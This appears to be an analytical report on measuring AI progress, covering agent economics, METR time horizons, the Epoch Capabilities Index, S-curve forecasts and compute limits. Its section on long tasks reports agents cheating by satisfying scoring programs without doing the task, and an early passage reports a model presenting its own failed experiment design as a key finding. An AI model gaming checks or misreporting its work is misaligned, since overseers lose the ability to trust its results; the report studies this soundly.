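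Unclear goals cause other failures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. Astra planned a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

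Newer models did not close the gap. The two models with the highest ECI scores were among the six that fell short in Hong's November test. But Epoch AI's average leaves out some progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks once models master them, the average will rise more slowly than the models' usefulness.

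Review and rare errors matter because they cost money. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a professional if the result is unusable. This is cheaper than going straight to the professional if

c + r + (1 − p) × H + q × L < H.

Here c is the cost of running the AI, r is the cost of checking its work, p is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the professional's price. The last term on the left covers errors that nobody notices in time, where q is their probability and L is the damage they do.

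Before counting checking and hidden errors, trying AI first saves the client money only if its success rate exceeds its cost divided by the cost of a freelancer, which is $600 for the average RLI project. If Fable 5 spends its full $150 limit, it must succeed 25% of the time to break even. It succeeded 15.8% of the time, so trying it first would cost an average of $655 per project. Opus 4.8, at its $50 limit, would break even at 8.3%, which is what it scored. Agents do not always spend the full limit, so the true thresholds are lower. But two hours of checking at the freelancers' average rate of about $24 an hour would raise each threshold by 8 percentage points. A $50,000 mistake on one project in 200 would add an average of $250 per project, more than the AI itself costs.

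A model can therefore improve for years without changing what a client buys, until a small further gain makes it worth using. Hong and colleagues expect much more economic impact as AI passes this point on one task after another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Both can be right, because the threshold differs between tasks, so sudden changes in individual tasks can add up to a gradual change overall. The impacts would come closer together if one new model passed many thresholds at once.

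Clients could save more if they knew in advance which projects the AI would get right. Narayanan illustrates this with two hypothetical agents, each 70% accurate. One succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, so a company can give it just those. The other fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, so somebody has to check all its work. If each agent tries every task five times, the first gets 70% of the tasks right on all five attempts, and the second only 17%. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at could be used to distinguish them.

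His team measured reliability separately from accuracy, including how consistent agents are, how well they cope with small changes, whether they recognize their failures, and how bad those failures are. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that companies can currently have agents with any two of three properties, but not all three at once: general-purpose, automated, and fit for high-stakes work.

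Some newer benchmarks do measure repeated success. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right, to 91%, if its failures are completely random. A company would want to know which, because the consistent model is easier to use despite its lower accuracy.

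### Firms, workers and revenue

Data on whole companies also show larger gains in activity than in results. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues estimated that pull requests increased by a factor of 2.09. In work MIT Sloan described that September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

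Narayanan's division of a programmer's job predicts something close to this. If writing code is a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, total output rises by 27%. The agreement is partly luck, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work. But we would expect this result if people still have to decide what to build and answer for what they release.

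McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This measure is crude, since a company whose gain grows from 1% to 10% answers yes both times. Even so, a net increase in firms seeing gains should have raised the share. Competition could explain some of this. If AI cuts costs for every firm in an industry, prices may fall and customers get the benefit. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* reports lasting productivity gains in its own business surveys, which fits that explanation.

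Use of AI is spreading steadily but not explosively. In US Census surveys, the share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half would be using it in just under five years. Workers report deeper changes than this slow rise suggests. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos (*One in five workers delegate work to AI*), one in five workers said AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7.1% of respondents.

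Jobs are a poor measure of how much AI can do. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of over 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Narayanan replies that in every case his team examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. He also notes that employment among translators has been roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. He attributes this to cheaper translation increasing demand. If so, stable employment does not show that AI had little effect, because the same number of translators may be handling far more text. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

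Revenue is the best evidence that AI already matters outside the laboratory. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $135 billion, only around 0.1% of the world economy.

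OpenAI's revenue more than tripled while the share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth. Much of the growth must have come from existing users spending more, or from consumers and firms abroad. Companies that already know the product are unlikely to be spending heavily out of curiosity. But their spending does not measure how much they gain, and programmers who run many agents at once can spend a lot on code that nobody releases. For consumers, revenue understates the benefit, because many pay nothing. Stanford HAI estimates that Americans got $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it.

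### What a lag counts against

The maintainers' reviews, RLI and Epoch AI's office tasks do not depend on how fast organisations change. In each, an agent does some work and people judge whether the result is good enough. Poor results on these tests mean that benchmark scores overstated what the agents could do, at least without more help. The Census and McKinsey figures also reflect the speed of adoption, and even a perfect model would take time to spread. They are evidence against forecasts of quick economic change, but weak evidence about capability.

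Even a large gap in capability need not mean slow progress. RLI's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is a big step on the S-curve that Epoch AI uses to compare benchmarks, and another step of the same size would take it to 58%. This is only an illustration, since better scaffolds and more spending contributed to the first step and may not do so again. But the rise so far is already a reason to doubt that a score of 2.5% in 2025 meant AI was decades from doing freelance work.

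Narayanan's reliability results are stronger evidence against the middle version of the claim, that the present trend will carry AI further than most people expect. They suggest that one of the abilities employers care about most has improved much more slowly than headline scores. Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, says AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, because it "cannot operate without supervision". If reliability keeps improving by only a few points a year, supervision could remain necessary for a long time even as models solve harder problems.

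Critics of the normal-technology view tend to accept that AI's economic effects will be slow. The essayist oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how different the labour market will look in 2035. She objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, because they may be gradual only at first. Her objection is logically sound, but it gives no reason to expect the later effects to be fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone. For example, AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not happen. This unpredictability should also make people cautious about confident forecasts of slow change.

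The lag also matters least in AI research, where the strong version of the claim needs progress to be fast. An AI company that uses its own model for research has no customer to persuade and few old procedures to replace. Narayanan allows for this by limiting his argument to a world without a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He adds that even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years to establish that a treatment works. This is a good argument that cures would come slowly, but it doesn't show that superintelligent AI would be slow to arrive.

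Mollick claims that today's models could cause ten more years of disruption, while Patel complains that they are not good enough. If Mollick is right and slow organisations cause the lag, customers should get more and more out of the same model for years after its release. If Patel is right and the models' weaknesses cause it, most gains should come soon after a better model appears. Epoch AI's experience fits the second pattern, since it began automating its basic charts once Fable 5.1 could make them properly. But Epoch AI is a small organisation that studies AI for a living, so it can change its habits much faster than a bank or a hospital.

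## Is measured progress speeding up, holding steady or slowing?

AI progress sped up in 2024 and has roughly held the faster pace since, according to the two most widely used measures. The strong version of the claim requires the doubling time to shorten. That has happened once, but public figures up to November 2026 show no clear second instance. Both measures have serious weaknesses, some of which could make progress look faster than it is.

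### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do its tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR used such estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks.

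Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The agent's ability sets a, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is 0, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) equals a/b. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1 and the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

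The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates of the task length the model could handle: 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. On such a curve, every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so halving the length from 4 hours 49 minutes raises the odds from even to 3 to 2. The 50% figure was a record, although the model did no better than older ones at 80%. The lag at 80% was short-lived, as *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours.

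An agent with a 50% time horizon can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Agents are therefore more predictable than their success rates suggest, at least to someone who has already seen them try the task.

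### From benchmark scores to the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Nobody knows either number beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes (how steeply each benchmark's scores rise with capability) that most closely reproduced those scores.

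This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, C is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units above the easy one, and B is 3 units above A.

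Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single score also can't show where a model is specialised. Claude models, for example, did better than their capability scores predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

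Neither method uses release dates in its estimates, so the formulas do not force either series to grow steadily over time.

### The record since GPT-4

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent figures by up to 20%, so the 2025 figures may be slightly high. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For GPT-6 Astra, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays The Information's account of METR's newest tests. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI, which published Astra's in September 2026.

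| Model | Date | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes (3–10) | 128.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | 141.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | 149.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5–66) | – |
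| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on new tasks | 167 |

People quote very different doubling times for the horizon, and most of them come from METR.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 (January 2026 estimate) | 196 days, or about 7 months | 3.6× |
| Models since 2023 (same estimate) | 131 days, or about 4 months | 7× |
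| Models since 2024 (same estimate) | 89 days, or about 3 months | 17× |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

The first three rows differ only in their starting date. A later start gives a faster pace because the horizon grew slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and then twelvefold in nine months. The last row is from Faisal, who doesn't say which models it covers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. On the institute's own cybersecurity tasks, 2026 models have done better than expected from the trend since 2024.

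The ECI rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024. The two series are fairly consistent. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and every four months at 15.

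Since then the pace has been steady. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the ECI had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, or about 16 points a year. METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than its January figure for models since 2024. Public models may lag behind progress inside the companies, though. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

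On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% when Epoch AI released the set in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, the best 2025 score on the rest would have been only about 9%. The jump is real, but it is weak evidence of acceleration, because any benchmark score rises fast in the middle of its S-curve.

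### Eight curves on four metrics

Anyone can draw a steepening curve through past data, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predict new data. The paper compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked its predictions against the next six months, and then repeated the test with later cutoff dates.

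The analysis covered four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, a single straight line did clearly worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

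A pair of straight lines means that progress sped up once, while a hyperbola means that it keeps accelerating, as the strong version predicts for the coming years. On each individual metric, several steadily steepening curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could show that progress had accelerated but not whether it had sped up once or kept accelerating.

Reasoning models may not explain all of the ECI's change of pace, which dates from April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview. But researchers can't date a change very precisely from a few models, and developers were already using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at the time.

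WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained them for much. Epoch AI suggests this lack of training as a possible reason. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

### How far behind the systems of early 2025 are

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Extending the seven-month doubling time that METR then reported would have given forecasts of 3.6 hours for March 2026 and about 6 hours for September. METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in March, and Astra's horizon of a work week is about 40 hours. The forecasts were too low by a factor of at least four for March and more than six for September.

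The ECI shows a similar pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 23 months earlier. Astra scored 25 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet after only 18 months.

So the people who called the systems of early 2025 primitive were right about the tasks these measures cover, which are mostly programming, mathematics and questions with definite answers. The objections below concern how precisely one can state the gap and whether it is as wide for other work.

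### Too few long tasks, and agents that cheat

The most recent horizons are also the least reliable. METR's early 2026 suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest, so its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real or a statistical artefact. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours with that suite as unreliable.

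Adding long tasks makes METR's estimates more precise. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But new tasks also change the trend. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, mainly because the tasks were different. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledges that some of the speed-up between its 2025 and 2026 figures comes from the choice of tasks.

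*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from 2026, argued that METR needed tasks lasting between 16 hours and five days. It also objected that METR did not test models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that had made them much more useful to programmers in late 2025. METR's website now lists both among the scaffolds it chooses from. In November 2026, METR responded to the first complaint with a new suite of much longer tasks, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

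Cheating is harder to fix. An agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such attempts with language models and keywords, then several people review the suspicious ones and rescore them. In June 2026, the choice of how to score cheating affected GPT-5.6 Sol's result more than anything else. METR got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on that choice. From 11 to 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

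No scoring rule lets METR reliably measure an agent's ability when the agent cheats. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure may underrate an agent that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. METR called the June figures not robust, and they are best left out of any trend.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task gets twice as long. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the relationship from the data instead. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and plotted this against the time people needed. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon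 with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curves also predicted success better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fit.

The best models crossed the easy stretch during the acceleration of 2024, which made part of their gain easier to achieve. Their horizon rose twelvefold, from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the next February.

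The easy stretch does not explain the whole acceleration. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon went from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, all of it above the easy stretch. That is one doubling every 113 days, still much faster than one every seven months. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but the ECI, which does not use human times, also shows the faster pace. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their finding suggests that another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks could make progress look faster or slower than it is.

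The ECI has a similar weakness. Its points are convenient for comparing models, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 takes as much improvement as going from 130 to 140, or makes as much difference to a user.

METR has tried measuring progress in money, a unit that means the same everywhere. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve equal improvements, and below that budget the agent is the cheaper choice. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speed they gain. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest estimated expenditure horizon was $3,300. The newer models clearly did better,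 but one contest with very small gains can't show how fast the expenditure horizon is growing.

### Both yardsticks favour work that a computer can check

Ho and colleagues found that ECI capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. This agreement is only limited confirmation of either trend, because both measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can score automatically, and developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. If developers spend more on that training, both measures will rise faster, even if the models improve no faster at anything else.

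Some evidence supports this worry. In METR's November 2026 update, the models did poorly on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Transformer's earlier *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, the half that most resembled real work.

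These results show that models are worse at such work, but not whether they are improving at it more slowly. Low scores can rise as quickly as high ones, as those on FrontierMath did. METR reports that horizons in several other fields have also grown exponentially, from different starting levels, but most of those fields too have tasks with clear answers. To find out whether judgement is improving at the same pace, METR would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models.

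Naam makes a more direct case that real work is different, using figures from inside two AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on researchers' actual tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a factor of three or four, which is seven or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

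A constant gap of that size would delay progress without changing its pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies, which would mean that the gap is widening. This is the best evidence so far that the measures exaggerate the pace of progress. However, it covers only five months at one company, and as researchers come to trust their agents more, they may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

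### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, links the acceleration to reinforcement learning. It estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

That condition now holds, since reinforcement learning took up most training compute by October 2026. But the public figures don't show the slowdown. METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and the ECI's pace has not dropped either. These figures could miss a recent slowdown, because a model released in September 2026 reflects training decisions made months earlier, and a trend fitted over two years changes slowly even after the underlying pace has dropped.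 The prediction was for 2026 or 2027, so a fair test needs another year of models.

### Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

Early data cannot refute the sceptics' maxim that exponentials eventually become S-curves. In its simplest form, the S-curve is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where h is the horizon, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the date at which h reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as K × e^(r(t − m)), an ordinary exponential. If a forecaster doubles the ceiling and moves the midpoint one doubling time later, the early part of the curve hardly changes. Early data can therefore reveal the growth rate but not the ceiling.

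The S-curve falls below the exponential by a fraction h/K, the current horizon divided by its ceiling. At 10% of its ceiling, the horizon is 10% below the exponential. The doubling time also lengthens, but only slightly at first.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time, if 4 months at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
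| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| 75% | 75% | 16 months |

If time horizons followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 160 hours, Mythos Preview, at 16 hours, would be only 10% below the exponential. That gap would be too small to detect, because METR's interval for the model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR adds that when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings.

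*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The S-curve matched the data better than METR's exponential did, and its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. If the S-curve is right, time horizons measured in hours were growing fastest on that date and have grown more slowly since.

The better match is partly due to how Ge and colleagues measured it. They minimised the error in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate the fit. METR fits the logarithm, which gives each doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on data they had used to fit them. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

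New models soon contradicted this curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. The leading models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes around the midpoint, so this curve levels off at a little over three hours. The preprint, dated 9 February 2026, did not include Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had already reported 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a very wide interval. Eleven days later METR added Opus 4.6. Even after METR's correction in March, the estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5 hours.

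Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for language models' basic abilities and one for reasoning. The basic-abilities curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The model's projections stay close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then flatten. Both models' projections turned out too low, because Mythos Preview was already far above the seven-month trend in March.

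The idea behind the second model is still useful. Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, the product can keep growing rapidly until the last midpoint and then level off. Todd describes the same process more optimistically, arguing that researchers find a new driver of progress every year or two. If he is right, the horizon can keep doubling after the gains from reinforcement learning run out, but only if the next driver arrives before then. We can't tell from past horizons whether it will.

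## What could slow progress: chips, power, data, money and deliberate pauses

Past horizons can't show when growth will slow, but the resources used to achieve them might. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that developers have achieved much of the recent progress by increasing inputs that cannot keep growing at the same rate. He doesn't dispute the gains, but says each equal step in performance requires multiplying the spending again, which is easy while the sums are small and soon becomes impossible.

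### A cheap start

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Roughly 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so getting from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

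Ord then compares how much compute reinforcement learning and pretraining need for similar gains. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Other researchers' estimates suggest that a similar gain would take 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, six instead of three, that gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

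Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute enormously because they started with so little. The table shows how much total training compute grows when a developer multiplies reinforcement learning compute by ten and leaves pretraining unchanged.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
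| 100% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 9.2× |

Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. A second millionfold increase would add far more to the total because it would start from a much larger base. xAI's Grok 4, for example, seems to have used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase for Grok 4 would require replacing every chip in the data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then using five years of the world's electricity.

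Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replies that the evidence is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few points. OpenAI also had little reason to save compute while reinforcement learning used so little of it. In small experiments by other researchers, one newer training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. The figure of 10,000 is best read as a rough estimate for early reasoning models, and the million is weaker because it needs a second rough conversion. But the table doesn't depend on either figure. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by at least 5.5, however good the methods are. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not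 quite reached that point but were close.

### How long a new ability stays expensive

Developers can also keep improving results by letting models think for longer. Ord worries that a company pays for training once but for thinking every time someone uses the model. In his example from the early reasoning models, most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate an hourly rate for AI agents: the cost of running an agent on a task divided by the hours a person would need. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it fails. METR seems to have had only estimated prices for the OpenAI models,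 and Ord suspects they were several times too high, so the comparison with human pay is weak. The steep rise in hourly cost near each model's limit is better supported, because a wrong price would multiply all of a model's costs by the same factor.

Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. At Epoch's estimated rate, o3's $350 would fall to the human price within six to eight months. Costs may fall more slowly in real work, since small models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

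Both sides can be right, because an ability that costs 30 times too much at first would become affordable after one and a half to two years if prices fell at Epoch AI's rates. If every generation starts out equally overpriced, customers get each ability late, but new abilities still reach them at the same pace as before. They fall further behind only if each generation starts out more overpriced than the last. Ord sees moderate evidence of this, but it comes from a handful of models on one chart.

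In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers had room for about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, and that METR's time horizons might keep rising after that because METR doesn't limit what an agent spends. The fast pace of 2026 therefore doesn't refute his prediction, and neither would rising horizons in 2027 if costs rose just as fast. A fair test would compare horizons at a fixed cost per task.

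### Chips and longer training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, so a better model doesn't always need a larger training run.

Developers have achieved this growth with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, frontier models would reach runs of about nine months around 2027, and longer runs make little economic sense. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth would slow to 3.6-fold.

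The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. A dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing power each year, so 2.5-fold growth requires spending to rise about 1.7-fold a year.

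The leading developers' compute spending is growing faster than the market because they are taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts this growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A company that started with 10% of the market and grew at Anthropic's rate would need all of it in under three years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects this limit to matter within a few years, because the leading developers would then depend much more directly on how many chips the world makes.

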